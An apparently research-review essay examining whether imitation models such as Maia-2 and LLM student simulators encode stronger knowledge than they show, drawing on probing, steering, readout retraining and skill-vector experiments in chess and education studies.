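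The researchers then predicted moves with the model for the selected group. This beat their baseline by up to 6.6% when only the top prediction counted, and by up to 39.1% when any of the top three did. But the baseline ran the same seven models and took the most confident prediction, so the comparison measures the benefit of knowing the players' level, not how well a model trained on move sequences predicts moves compared with one that sees the position.

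The results show that players of different strengths have recognizably different opening habits, which a model can learn without knowing which moves are good. But the results don't extend to the positions where most of the interesting mistakes happen. Move prediction was least accurate around half-move 50, where the advantage over the baseline nearly disappeared. Zhong and colleagues attribute this largely to the unpredictability of the weakest and strongest players. The models' limits probably matter at least as much, because by then nearly every position is new and the last four moves give little information about it.

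### The loss that shortcuts leave behind

Those who think prediction requires knowing better reply that a shallow predictor leaves avoidable loss, which training rewards a larger model for removing. Suppose the player who loves captures faces two kinds of position that look alike and are equally common. The capture is worth 0.50 in the first kind, as before, but only 0.10 in the second. With β = 5, the player captures 71% of the time in the first and 24% in the second. A model that can't tell them apart has to predict about 48% for both, and learning to tell them apart lowers its average loss by 0.11. So a bias doesn't remove the incentive to calculate, as long as the player's choices still depend on the moves' true values.

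Christiano argues, much as Krueger does, that training favors models of the process that produces the data over general habits. Modeling that process helps an imitator learn the better action only if the process involves that action. When a demonstrator follows a simple rule, an imitator can model them faithfully by learning only that rule.

Chess data give the reply limited support. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports that the strongest versions of Stockfish predicted even fairly weak players better than weaker versions did. But the gain was small for such a large difference in strength. For players rated around 1900, the depth-15 version matched only two percentage points more moves than the depth-1 version, and the depth-5 version did worse than either. Adding a short search to the Maia models lowered their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is evidence against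 that particular search more than against calculation in general, since Jacob and colleagues later obtained small gains by keeping the search close to human play.

Larger models do predict human chess moves better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, a family of networks trained on games by players of all levels. The network with 5 million parameters predicted 55.4% of human moves, compared with 56.6% for the one with 23 million and 57.1% for the one with 79 million. Adding search to another model, with 355 million parameters, raised its accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error is avoidable, because people don't always play the same move in the same position. We also can't tell from accuracy alone whether the larger networks calculate better or have learned more habits.

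Researchers could test this by training networks of increasing size only on weak players' moves, without the results of the games, and probing them for the quality of each move. If the avoidable loss pushes networks to calculate, the probes should recover more information about move quality than the output probabilities contain, and more than probes of untrained networks recover. The difference should grow with network size. Maia-2 can't be used for this test because it also learned from experts.

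Artificial demonstrators would make the test sharper still. One program could capture by a fixed rule that ignores whether the capture works, and another could add a fixed bonus for captures to an engine's evaluation. Both would make many bad captures, but only the second program's choices would depend on whether the opponent could refute them. On the shortcut view, an imitator of the first program won't learn to find refutations, however large it is. If even a large imitator of the second program didn't learn to find them, that would cast serious doubt on the reply about avoidable loss.

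## The view that stronger knowledge comes from other data and is held back

Almost no real imitation model has learned only from weak demonstrators. Maia-2 trained on both experts' and beginners' games, and large language models train on text by people ranging from schoolchildren to mathematicians. A third possible explanation for stronger knowledge is therefore that a model learns better actions from the stronger demonstrators in its data, and keeps that knowledge but doesn't show it when imitating a weak one.

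People who hold this view accept most of the case for the shortcut view. Predicting beginners' mistakes may teach a model very little about good moves, but that doesn't matter if it has already learned them from other data.

### Why a few strong demonstrators can be enough

In the earlier example of the tempting capture, knowing whether the capture was sound lowered the loss by 0.26 on strong players and by only 0.0002 on beginners. If one player in ten is strong and the model is given each player's rating, the average reduction is about 0.026, more than a hundred times the reduction on beginners alone. If only one player in a hundred is strong, the average reduction is still about twelve times the reduction on beginners alone.

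A small number of strong players can make the calculation worth learning, but training on their games doesn't require the network to run it when the rating is set low. The network might still evaluate the capture for every player, because that is simpler than switching the calculation on and off, and not use the result for beginners. Or it might evaluate the capture only when the rating is high. People might describe both cases as the model holding back its knowledge, but a probe could find the result at the low setting only in the first. In the second, the ability is in the weights, but the network hasn't applied it to the current position.

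The strong demonstrators also don't have to be human. Online text includes games played by chess engines, so a language model can learn some moves that no person would have found.

### What a model of many people might learn

In May 2022, AI safety researchers Chris van Merwijk and Joar Skalse listed several algorithms that a model might learn from the writing of very many people. They had thought about it for less than an hour and expected each idea to be wrong as stated. The list is still useful because the algorithms differ in how much knowledge fine-tuning (further training on a comparatively small amount of data) could bring out.

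The simplest algorithm for imitating human writers is a lookup table. The model infers from the prompt which person or subculture is writing and runs a separate subroutine for them. With an unfamiliar kind of writer, it blends the people it has learned and still sounds like a typical human. Fine-tuning such a model would do little more than make it imitate a slightly different person.

A more compact alternative is a latent space, an internal map of the kinds of people who write. The model estimates where the writer falls on the map, and that position determines what it appears to know and believe about each topic. The abilities are still partitioned, since each position activates some subroutines and suppresses others. Van Merwijk and Skalse thought that fine-tuning couldn't easily make this model superhuman either, presumably because no position on the map activates all the subroutines.

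Van Merwijk had already proposed a bolder hypothesis, the most literal version of the idea that knowledge is held back. In it, the model learns one general ability that exceeds any person's, plus a list of constraints on where to fall short. A prompt unlike anything in the training data might fall outside those constraints, and the model would then show its full ability. Fine-tuning could also bring out that ability fairly quickly, at least in specific contexts.

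One commenter objected that if the general ability is the simple part and the constraints are deviations from it, a model should learn the ability first. Models that predict people less accurately should then be more intelligent than models that predict them well, but usually the opposite is true. The hypothesis could still hold if networks learn the ability and the constraints at the same time.

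The last main possibility is a meta-reasoner, a model that uses broad knowledge of the world to reason about the writer. It infers which facts the writer knows, and what someone who knows those facts but not others would say. It should therefore handle combinations of traits it has never seen. For example, if every Trump supporter in its data were Christian, it could still work out what a Zen Buddhist Trump supporter would write. Fine-tuning it with rewards could in effect make the imagined writer someone who knows everything and plans well. The model would then outperform everyone in its data, because it has the knowledge to play that part. Van Merwijk and Skalse also described a variant that reasons about math or history much as a person does, while separately judging what the writer would say. They expected it to behave similarly.

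The meta-reasoner resembles Yudkowsky's actress, who plays you by guessing your errors. But its training data also includes many other people's writing, so it could have learned the right answers from them rather than from studying your errors.

Imitators seem unlikely to be pure lookup tables, because imitators of different people benefit from one another's data. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 30 chess players. They trained a language model on 100,000 records from a pool of 100 players, then specialized it for each simulator on 1,000 records from that player. Performance dropped when they replaced the pooled records with repeated records from a single player. This suggests that the simulators share something, but it may be common habits more than knowledge of good moves.

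### Could one prompt reach all of it?

A commenter on van Merwijk's earlier proposal thought some version of it had to be true, at least for facts and programming. A large model has memorized more of Wikipedia and learned more programming languages than any person, even if a specialist still knows a few of those languages better. When the model imitates one writer, it shows only what that writer would know, but across all possible prompts it shows more than any individual knows.

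The commenter argued that anyone who thinks this larger pool is out of reach has to make the remarkable claim that no prompt, fine-tuning or reward training could ever draw on more than one person's share at a time. Van Merwijk found a weaker version quite plausible, in which no single prompt reaches all the knowledge but a set of prompts might. Some of it might come out only if the prompt reads as though, for instance, an American gun-rights activist had written it.

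How much this matters depends on the task. A user who needs one fact from chemistry and another from law can ask two questions and combine the answers. Scattered knowledge is a bigger obstacle for a proof or program whose every step draws on several kinds of expertise. With weak demonstrators, it also matters whether the better answer is available in the same context as the worse one. A model could play excellent chess when the prompt describes a grandmaster, yet have nothing better than a beginner's move in its activations when the prompt describes a beginner.

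The commenter thought that how much knowledge is accessible was an empirical question that arguments couldn't settle. The exchange produced no measurements, but education researchers have since made some for other purposes.

### The competence paradox

Simulated students let trainee teachers practice without a classroom, and let developers try out test questions before real pupils see them. A simulated student who knows too much is useless for both. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a "competence paradox", in which developers train a model to be broadly capable and then ask it to behave like someone who understands only part of a subject.

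They attribute the paradox to what they call prior-knowledge entanglement. They argue that once a model has learned a method for solving a problem, it can't discard it, and that the expert's method continues to shape the model's reasoning even when a prompt asks for a novice.

This should affect the kind of mistakes the model makes. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one will say that 52 − 38 is 26, and will get 71 − 45 wrong for the same reason. A model that starts from the correct method may get the first problem wrong, then make a different kind of mistake on the second or get it right. Yuan and colleagues therefore require a simulator to apply its assigned misconception wherever it is relevant, including to equivalent problems and throughout a long conversation. Elsewhere it should perform at the student's level, without expert shortcuts or random errors.

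Stable errors would be weak evidence against entanglement, though, because a model that imitates well enough could keep making them while knowing the correct answer. Yuan and colleagues offer a conceptual argument but no experiment. Researchers would have to check the activations to find out whether expert knowledge shapes a model's reasoning while it gives a novice's answer.

### Simulated fifth-graders

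Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with real ones. They used almost 72,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades four to six had given to questions about texts they had read, from a set of 156. The researchers told six language models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would, and added that the student might not always be right. Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as a real one.

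The real pupils in the comparison group answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. A mixture of real pupils' answers and perfect ones would match the models' averages if only 5 to 14% of the answers came from pupils. Random guessing, which was right 37.8% of the time, reproduced the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models. Giving the instructions in Norwegian made little difference.

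Firmer instructions didn't work reliably. When Balog and Bakken told two of the models to act like a below-average student, the instruction had little effect on one. The other followed it but still didn't match the spread of real scores.

Limiting what the models could remember worked better. A model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and then had to answer from those notes without the text. The gap between the simulated and real averages shrank from 28 percentage points to 4 for Llama 3.3, and from 29 to 13 for GPT-5.4. Keeping a random selection of facts worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones.

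Even then, the simulated pupils mostly struggled with different questions from the real ones. Across the six models, the correlation between question difficulty for simulated and real pupils was between 0.22 and 0.38, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. The memory limit made the scores more realistic by taking the text away, so the improvement doesn't show that a model can hold back something it has access to.

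These results support half of the view. The models have reading skills that fifth-graders lack, and telling them to imitate a fifth-grader doesn't remove those skills. But the models show them in nearly every answer, so the skills aren't hidden. To test for hidden knowledge, we need a model that gives the weak answer.

### Misconceptions that slip

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulators with much more specific instructions. Each simulated child's profile listed what the child understood, which misconceptions to keep and how to reason. Teachers talked with the simulated children about first-grade addition, third-grade subtraction with regrouping (borrowing from the next digit), or a mystery substance in a fifth-grade science lesson.

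The researchers examined 3,339 utterances by simulated children from 130 conversations. They call it competence leakage when a simulated child shows more ability than its profile allows. The child used knowledge or methods it wasn't supposed to have in 36.5% of violations in the addition task, 66.9% in subtraction and 55.4% in science. Another form of leakage, in which the child showed too much insight into its own thinking or learned when it was supposed to stay confused, appeared in 8 to 12% of violations.

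These percentages don't measure how often simulators leak, because Xu and colleagues selected only conversations in which human raters had already found at least one violation. The two forms of leakage make up less than half of the violations in the adding task, so the simulated first-graders often departed from their profiles in other ways.

The researchers then took leaks from the subtraction and science conversations and put the teacher's question to five model configurations again. GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played the children, produced another violation 61.7% of the time when given only the subtraction question, and between 70 and 90% of the time when it also saw or re-created the preceding conversation. In science, the rates were 21.6% for the question alone and between 33 and 47% with the conversation. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a conversation, keeping up a misconception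 competes with responding to the teacher.

More capable models generally leaked less, which seems to conflict with the fifth-grader study. In that study, the stronger model in both the Gemini pair and the GPT pair was even closer to perfect than the weaker one. The instructions may explain the difference. A profile specifies which mistakes to make, and better models follow it better, whereas a model given only "typical fifth-grader" has to work out the mistakes itself. The comparison between models in the leakage study is also biased, because the researchers chose situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed.

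More reasoning didn't reliably reduce leaking. Compared with no reasoning, high reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 leak slightly less when it got only the question, but more when it also got the conversation.

Of the student studies, this one comes closest to showing that knowledge is held back. If a simulated child defends a misconception and then suddenly uses the correct method, the model was very likely able to use that method all along. But it may not have worked out the correct answer until the teacher's next question prompted it to.

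### Do the models know novices at all?

A model can also fail to act like a novice because it misjudges what novices do. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used 630 remarks from ten university students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a student's latest remark and asked how likely the student was to get the next step right. Its forecasts averaged 69%, while the students succeeded about 36% of the time. When GPT-4.1 was also given the problem and the student's earlier work, its average forecast rose to 83%.

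Part of this overestimate came from the question's format. When the model had to answer yes or no, it overestimated the students by only 6 percentage points with the short context and 20 with the longer one. But in both formats, it could barely tell the steps that students would get right from those they would get wrong.

GPT-4.1 also continued the students' remarks poorly, writing long, orderly passages where the students had been brief and hesitant. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model responded with a step-by-step solution of the whole problem.

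Borchers and colleagues attribute this to training data full of polished expert solutions, which leave out confusion and false starts. If they are right, part of the problem is that the data has too few examples of novice work. A model trained on such data would have expert knowledge because it learned from experts, as the view says, but it would show that knowledge because it never learned to predict novices well. Studying it would tell us little about what happens inside a model that does predict them well.

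### Training the knowledge away

Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, assume that prompting leaves a model's knowledge intact. They tried to remove that knowledge from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, by unlearning, which is further training meant to undo the effect of particular data. They used 2,074 multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python.

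For each question they wanted the model to forget, they replaced the right answer with three plausible wrong ones and trained the model toward those. They did this for 10 to 50% of the questions on 16 common programming concepts and kept other questions for testing. The original model was right about 85% of the time. Accuracy fell to around 75% at the lowest level of unlearning and to below 50% once they unlearned 40% or more of the questions. This training produced a more convincing novice than prompting alone did.

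Song and colleagues then trained the model on the correct answers to the questions it had unlearned. Accuracy rose again at every level of unlearning but didn't return to 85%, and the shortfall was larger when the model had unlearned more. In another version, a stronger language model explained the first model's mistakes, and training on those explanations also raised accuracy.

The partial recovery doesn't show that the recovered part was still in the model or that the rest was gone. Hundreds of correct answers can also teach a model Python, and Song and colleagues don't compare the recovery with what a model that never knew these concepts would learn from the same answers. It is also unclear how much the unlearning removed, because training toward wrong answers may just teach a model to give them. The same doubt applies to other models fine-tuned to answer wrongly.

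### The effect of training models to be helpful

The main problem with all this evidence is that the models prompted to act as students had been trained to do more than imitate. Developers had pretrained them on text, then trained them further to follow instructions and give helpful, correct answers. Yuan and colleagues describe today's models as trained to be capable and to correct themselves. When such a model breaks character to explain subtraction properly, it may be doing what that later training rewarded.

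Some of the knowledge may also come from the later training. Developers now often reward models for solving math and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and what a model learns that way doesn't come from imitating anyone.

The prompts are also a problem. An adult would write an instruction to simulate a fifth-grader, and in ordinary text an adult's idea of a child's answer would probably follow. A fairer experiment would give a model that has only been pretrained the first half of a real fifth-grader's test, mistakes included, and let it continue. The earlier experiment with Codex and buggy code came closer to this, and its result suggests that a model without much training in helpfulness can hold back a good deal of its ability.

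The simulators that Yang and colleagues trained on real students' records also suggest that poor imitation isn't inherent in language models. They predicted 51% of the chess players' moves, compared with 45% for Maia-2 and 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was prompted to imitate the same players. They also reproduced the mistakes of math students and English learners better than GPT-5.4 did.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the simulators changed their answers after a tutor's guidance. In chess, they switched 91% of the time to the move the tutor was steering them toward. This doesn't show that they already knew the move, because some of the guidance explained the correction, and about a fifth of their training examples showed how to revise an answer after guidance.

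### What each view predicts

Researchers need to test models that produce the weak behavior in order to tell the three views apart. They could probe a model's activations while it imitates a weak player. They could also take the readout that the model uses at a high skill setting and apply it to activations from a low one. This should improve play if the activations already contain the better move and only the final step discards it.

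The view that stronger knowledge comes from other data doesn't predict a single result for either test. A model with a general ability and constraints, or a meta-reasoner, could work out the better move and then override it, while a model with partitioned abilities might never work out that move when imitating a weak player.

Researchers can test this view against the claim that predicting mistakes requires knowing better by training a model only on weak players, which removes the other data. They can also give a weak-acting model a few correct examples and check whether any improvement spreads to problems the examples don't cover.

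| Test | Predicting mistakes requires knowing better | The imitator learns only shortcuts | Knowledge comes from other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe the activations at a low skill setting | The better move is there | Only what the weak player responds to is there | The better move is there if all skill levels share one calculation |
| Apply the high-skill readout to low-skill activations | Play improves | Little or no improvement | Play improves if the model discards the better move late |
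| Train only on weak players | The model still learns better moves | The model learns only their habits | The model has no source of better moves |
| Give a weak-acting model a few correct examples | It improves broadly | It improves only on similar cases | It improves broadly if it also learned from strong demonstrators |

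## Chess models told to play at a low rating

Unlike most of the simulated students, Maia-2 does give weak answers. At a low rating setting, the network might stop encoding something the good move depends on, such as an attack on a bishop, or it might still encode the attack but use it less in choosing a move. To find out which, Jiao and colleagues first read the network's internal states at each rating, then tried to extract good moves from its states at the beginner rating.

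### Where the rating enters Maia-2

Maia-2 processes a position in two stages. First, a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring squares, turns the board into eight grids of 64 numbers. The network receives the pieces' locations, whose turn it is and a few special rights such as castling, but not the players' ratings. In the second stage, Maia-2 converts each grid into a list of 1,024 numbers, called a token, and passes the eight tokens through two transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes the result.

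The ratings enter in the attention layers. Every token produces a query, a key and a value, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first one takes in. Tang and colleagues sort the ratings into 11 groups and give each group its own learned vector. If e_a is the vector for the player to move and e_o is the vector for the opponent, the network computes

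Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o)W

attention output = softmax(Q*Kᵀ/√d)V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, ⊕ joins two vectors end to end, W is a learned matrix, and d is the length of a query. The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one. Only the queries depend directly on the ratings, so in the first block a different rating changes which parts of the board description the network combines, but not the initial description.

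After the second block, the network averages the eight tokens into a single state of 1,024 numbers. The readout, one linear layer, turns that state into a score for every move. Maia-2 uses the same readout at every rating and gives it no separate information about the players, so any difference between the beginner's move and the expert's must come from the state.

Tang and colleagues found that changing a player's own rating changes the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating does so in at most 6%. Jiao and colleagues always gave both players the same rating.

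### Over a million blunders

The researchers ran Maia-2 at all 11 rating settings on Lichess positions that the engine Stockfish had evaluated. They kept the 2.28 million positions in which Maia-2's top choice was wrong at low ratings, then matched Stockfish's best move from some rating upward. The dataset consists of the 1,147,280 of these, about half, in which the top choice at the lowest rating was a blunder.

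They then chose 172 yes-or-no facts about the board, which they call concepts, to look for inside the network. Of these, 128 concern a single square. For example, one is true if the opponent has a piece on e5 that the player attacks more times than the opponent defends. The others include forks, in which one piece attacks two valuable ones, and pins, in which a piece shields its own king. A few are very simple, such as whether a player has exactly two bishops. A short program can compute each concept from the current position without looking ahead.

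In 93.6% of the positions, the beginner's blunder failed to address at least one of these facts that the expert's move did address.

### Probing the same board at different ratings

Jiao and colleagues trained 3,784 linear probes, one for each concept at each rating in each of the two transformer blocks. Half of each probe's examples contained the concept, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On average, the probes were right 96.0% of the time after the first block and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, accuracy barely changed with the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across the 11 settings.

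Probes trained separately for each rating could be equally accurate even if the network encoded the facts differently at each one, so the researchers also tested probes trained at one rating on states from another. Accuracy still averaged about 95.5%. It fell gradually as the ratings moved further apart, to a low of about 93% for probes trained at the highest rating and tested on states from the lowest. A lower rating seems to shift the states slightly while preserving the information in them.

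Probes could also decode the concepts almost perfectly on positions from the blunder dataset, even as the chosen move went from best to terrible. If a low rating caused blunders by preventing the network from representing attacked pieces, the probes should have failed when the moves got worse.

### Good moves from a beginner's states

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Jiao and colleagues next tried to turn the encoded facts into better moves. They froze the network except for the readout, which has about 1.9 million parameters, or 8.2% of the total. For each concept, they trained a new copy of the readout to pick the best move from the network's states at every rating, then tested it on positions it hadn't seen.

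They used only positions where the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the beginner's move was a blunder that didn't. Of the 172 concepts, 71 had the required 500 such positions. The table shows how often the model's top choice was the best move in held-out positions, including in the steering experiments described below.

| Rating setting | Original model | Random steering | Concept steering | Retrained readout |
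|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original model's numbers don't measure how well it plays in general, because the researchers chose only positions that it gets wrong when told to play below 1100. The lowest band combines that setting with 1100 to 1199, so all of the model's 14.4% in that band comes from the 1100 to 1199 setting.

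Even so, at ratings too low for the original model to find the best move, the retrained readouts cut the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0%. The average loss in winning chances fell from 15 percentage points to 2.6.

These readouts were trained on low-rating states, so they might have learned something specific to those states. To check, the researchers trained a second set only on states from the highest setting. The second set still found the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, and it was at most 2.9 points worse than the first set in any band.

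The original readout already picks the best move in all of these positions at the highest setting, but training it further at that setting still had an effect. This can be explained by cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the right move gets more probable, even after it has become the top choice. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the best move leads the blunder by 0.4 in the readout's scores at the highest rating, and lowering the rating reduces that lead by 0.9. The blunder then leads by 0.5. If retraining at the highest rating increases the best move's lead to 3, and lowering the rating still reduces it by about 0.9, the best move leads at both ratings. This explanation fits the probe results, which show that the states at high and low ratings are much alike.

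### Strengthening what is already active

The researchers also tried steering, which leaves Maia-2's weights unchanged. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a combination of 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each concept, they picked the features that best distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it. They then multiplied up to 20 of these features by a factor of 2 to 20 in the second transformer block and ran the rest of the network.

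Steering that multiplies a feature's activation can only strengthen features that are already active when the model plays as a beginner, because an activation of zero stays at zero when multiplied.

In the lowest rating band, steering raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%. Strengthening randomly chosen features raised it only to 16.3%, so a general disturbance of the network doesn't explain the improvement. Steering gave the facts more influence on the move but barely changed how well the concept probes could read them, with average accuracy shifting by less than one percentage point.

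Jiao and colleagues conclude that a low rating changes how Maia-2 uses what it encodes but doesn't remove the facts they measured. They don't claim that this is the only way the model adapts to a rating. They also note that successfully retraining the readout doesn't show that the effect originates there, since the ratings enter the model earlier.

### Stability that comes with the design

The constant probe accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Maia-2's first stage encodes the board before the model receives any rating. Each transformer block then adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so the board information reaches the end of the network unless later layers cancel it out. Removing information such as whether a player has two bishops would not obviously help the model predict beginners' moves.

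Jiao and colleagues also don't report how well their probes would do on an untrained network. Without that comparison, the 96% accuracy alone isn't enough to tell how much Maia-2 learned about chess, though the accuracy is still the same at all ratings.

One result in the 2024 paper on Maia-2 suggests that the network's internal information about a position isn't completely stable across ratings. Tang and colleagues used half a million positions to probe the network just before the attention blocks, where the ratings enter, and again at the end. The probes recovered simple facts, such as whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, equally well at all ratings. They recovered Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position less well at low ratings than at high ones, and less well at the end of the network than before the attention blocks.

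So a low rating may leave the network's information about the position intact while weakening the evaluation it computes from that information. The two sets of results are compatible because the 172 concepts exclude anything that requires an engine's evaluation. But the network may still contain the evaluation information even when a linear probe recovers less of it, because the attention blocks might have put it in a form that the probe can't read.

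A better test would use a network that has the rating from the start, such as Maia-3, which Tang and colleagues now recommend for new projects. Monroe and colleagues represent each of the 64 squares as a token and attach both players' ratings to every token before the first layer. Of the 352 numbers that describe a square, 256 represent the ratings. Maia-3 could therefore calculate something different for a beginner from the first layer on, which would make equal probe accuracy at all ratings much stronger evidence.

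One researcher has started to look inside the smallest version of Maia-3. *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* passes the activations at each depth through the model's own readout, as others did with Leela, to find where the model identifies a knight move that attacks both king and queen. Across 500 such forks, with the rating set to 2700, the score of the forking move typically jumped at the attention layer of the sixth of eight blocks. The post predicts that tactics will become readable in earlier layers as the rating goes up, but doesn't test this. If that's right, a network set to a low rating might identify the fork too late or not at all. The low rating would then remove the knowledge of the fork as well as its use.

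### Facts and plans

Most of the 172 concepts describe the current position, but a chess player also needs to look ahead. A beginner may see that a bishop is under attack and still miss that the obvious way to protect it loses the queen three moves later. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest planning over several moves as a topic for further work.

A chess network can contain plans that extend several moves ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied Leela using chess puzzles with a known best line of play. Cruz replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board and measured how much less likely Leela became to choose the correct move. In most types of puzzle with a five-move solution, counting both players' moves, replacing the activations for the fifth move's destination square made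 Leela less likely to choose the correct first move. Probes could also recover some information about the seventh move, though not accurately. Leela also seemed to consider more than one line of play.

In the same study, probes found information about the opponent's replies in Leela's activations, but replacing those activations gave no conclusive evidence that Leela used this information directly to choose a move.

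Maia-2 may not look ahead like this, since it was trained to predict human moves and Leela was trained to win. If it does, look-ahead in the convolutional stage would be identical at every rating, because the model doesn't use the ratings until later, while look-ahead in the attention blocks could depend heavily on the rating. Applying Cruz's method to the blunder positions at several ratings could show whether and where Maia-2 looks ahead, and how much the rating affects it.

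The retrained readouts are indirect evidence that the low-rating states contain more than static facts. Many of the best moves the readouts found presumably depend on what happens next, although the readouts also had some help in finding them.

### How much the training gave away

For example, the readout for the concept of a poorly defended enemy piece on e5 was trained and tested only on positions where the best move deals with that piece, which the researchers define as capturing it. Because this selection guarantees that the capture is good, the readout could do well by capturing on e5 whenever possible, without evaluating the move.

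Jiao and colleagues also tested each readout on positions chosen for other concepts. At ratings of 1200 and above, the readouts did worse on these positions, on average, than the original model. The researchers interpret this as evidence that each readout brings out knowledge of its own concept rather than playing better in general. I think the simple habit would explain the result at least as well, since a readout that captures on e5 too often should play badly when the best move is somewhere else.

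The habit can't explain all of the readouts' success. If the player's own piece is under attack, there are often many ways to move or defend it, and the readouts usually found the best one. Even for captures, there were sometimes several pieces that could make the capture. The low-rating states must therefore contain a good deal of information about which move is best. It is unclear how much of the decision came from the states and how much came from the choice of training positions.

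A fairer test would include positions where capturing the piece on e5 is a mistake. A readout that only learned to capture would still take the piece, while one that used the network's information about the position should often decline. It would also help to train a single readout on all the concepts and test whether it improves play at a low rating in ordinary positions. The study reports only separate readouts, so it hasn't shown that a generally stronger player can be recovered from the network's internal states at a low rating.

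Steering has a similar problem, because the researchers knew which fact mattered in each position and strengthened the features associated with it. A coach who tells a beginner to look at the bishop gives similar help, and many beginners would then find the right move. In that sense, the model at the low setting resembles a player who can use a fact once someone points it out. The finding is still meaningful, because steering would have achieved little if the network could not turn the fact into a good move.

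It is also easy to be wrong about what a feature represents. *Fork around and find out part 3*, a later post in the series on Maia-3, describes an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) that looked like a detector of knight forks. Disabling it lowered the average score of forking moves by 2.78, while disabling any other head in that layer changed it by no more than 0.14. But when a pawn made the same kind of fork, disabling the head made almost no difference. Further tests showed that the head raised the scores of good knight moves and lowered those of bad ones, especially aimless ones. Jiao and colleagues chose their features by how well they matched the concept labels, so a feature chosen for an attack on e5 might represent something closer to "capturing on e5 is good."

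### What the choice of positions leaves out

Tang and colleagues report that only about 22% of positions switch from a wrong move to the best one in the required way. Maia-2 already solves every position in the dataset at its highest setting, so the study can't show whether it knows the answer in positions that it gets wrong at every rating, or whether it has ability beyond the highest setting. Anyone who just wants the best move in these positions can turn the rating up.

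The accuracy figures also count only the top choice, so they leave out any probability the original model gives to the correct move when it ranks lower. In one puzzle with checkmate in a single move, Maia-2 didn't rank the winning move first until the rating reached 1500, but it gave that move a probability of 22% at 1100 and 45% at 1900. In a case like this, much of the better behavior is already visible in the output at low ratings.

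Maia-2 also learned from experts, which is the study's largest limitation on the question of weak demonstrators. The study supports the view that a model can learn better moves from other sources and use them less when it imitates a beginner. It can't show that a model can learn better moves by predicting beginners. Showing that would require a model trained only on weak players.

### A model that works out how good the players are

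An earlier chess model gives some evidence that doesn't depend on Maia-2's design. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the text of 16 million Lichess games. The models learned to predict the next character in move lists such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the board, the rules or any ratings. The larger of the two main models, with 50 million parameters, still made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish at its weakest level, which has a rating of roughly 1300.

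Players of different strengths make different moves, so a model that predicts moves well should estimate how strong the players are. Karvonen trained a linear probe on activations from the middle of the game to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, so about 21 percentage points came from what the model had learned. The study of Maia-2 lacks this comparison.

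A probe could also read the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the random network. To check that the model used this internal board, Karvonen erased a piece from it by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece from the activations. This raised the share of the model's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%.

Probes recovered the board best from the middle and later layers, and the players' skill best from the last one. Karvonen suggests that the model works out the board and some possible moves while separately estimating skill, then uses that estimate near the end to help choose a move. Tang and colleagues built a similar order into Maia-2, which processes the board first and the rating later. If Karvonen is right, a network can learn this order without being designed for it, which makes it less likely that the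 Maia-2 results are due only to its design. But where the probes worked best is only indirect evidence for Karvonen's suggestion.

### The skill vector

To try to change how well the model played, Karvonen then averaged its activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average. The difference is a skill vector, a direction in the model's activations that points from weak play toward strong play. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs should make the model continue the game as if the players were better, and subtracting it should do the opposite.

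Karvonen tested this over 5,000 games against Stockfish for each condition, both from the normal starting position and after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win in these percentages:

| Model and start of the game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
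| 50 million parameters, random opening | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, random opening | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

In games that opened with random moves, the larger model won few games without the vector, and adding the vector made its win rate 2.6 times as high. In normal games, adding the vector helped only slightly.

The likely reason is that strong players don't open with random moves. A model that predicts text should therefore treat a game that opens this way as one between weak players and continue it with weak moves. When Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random openings, the probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The model could play better than it did in these games, and the vector restored some of that ability.

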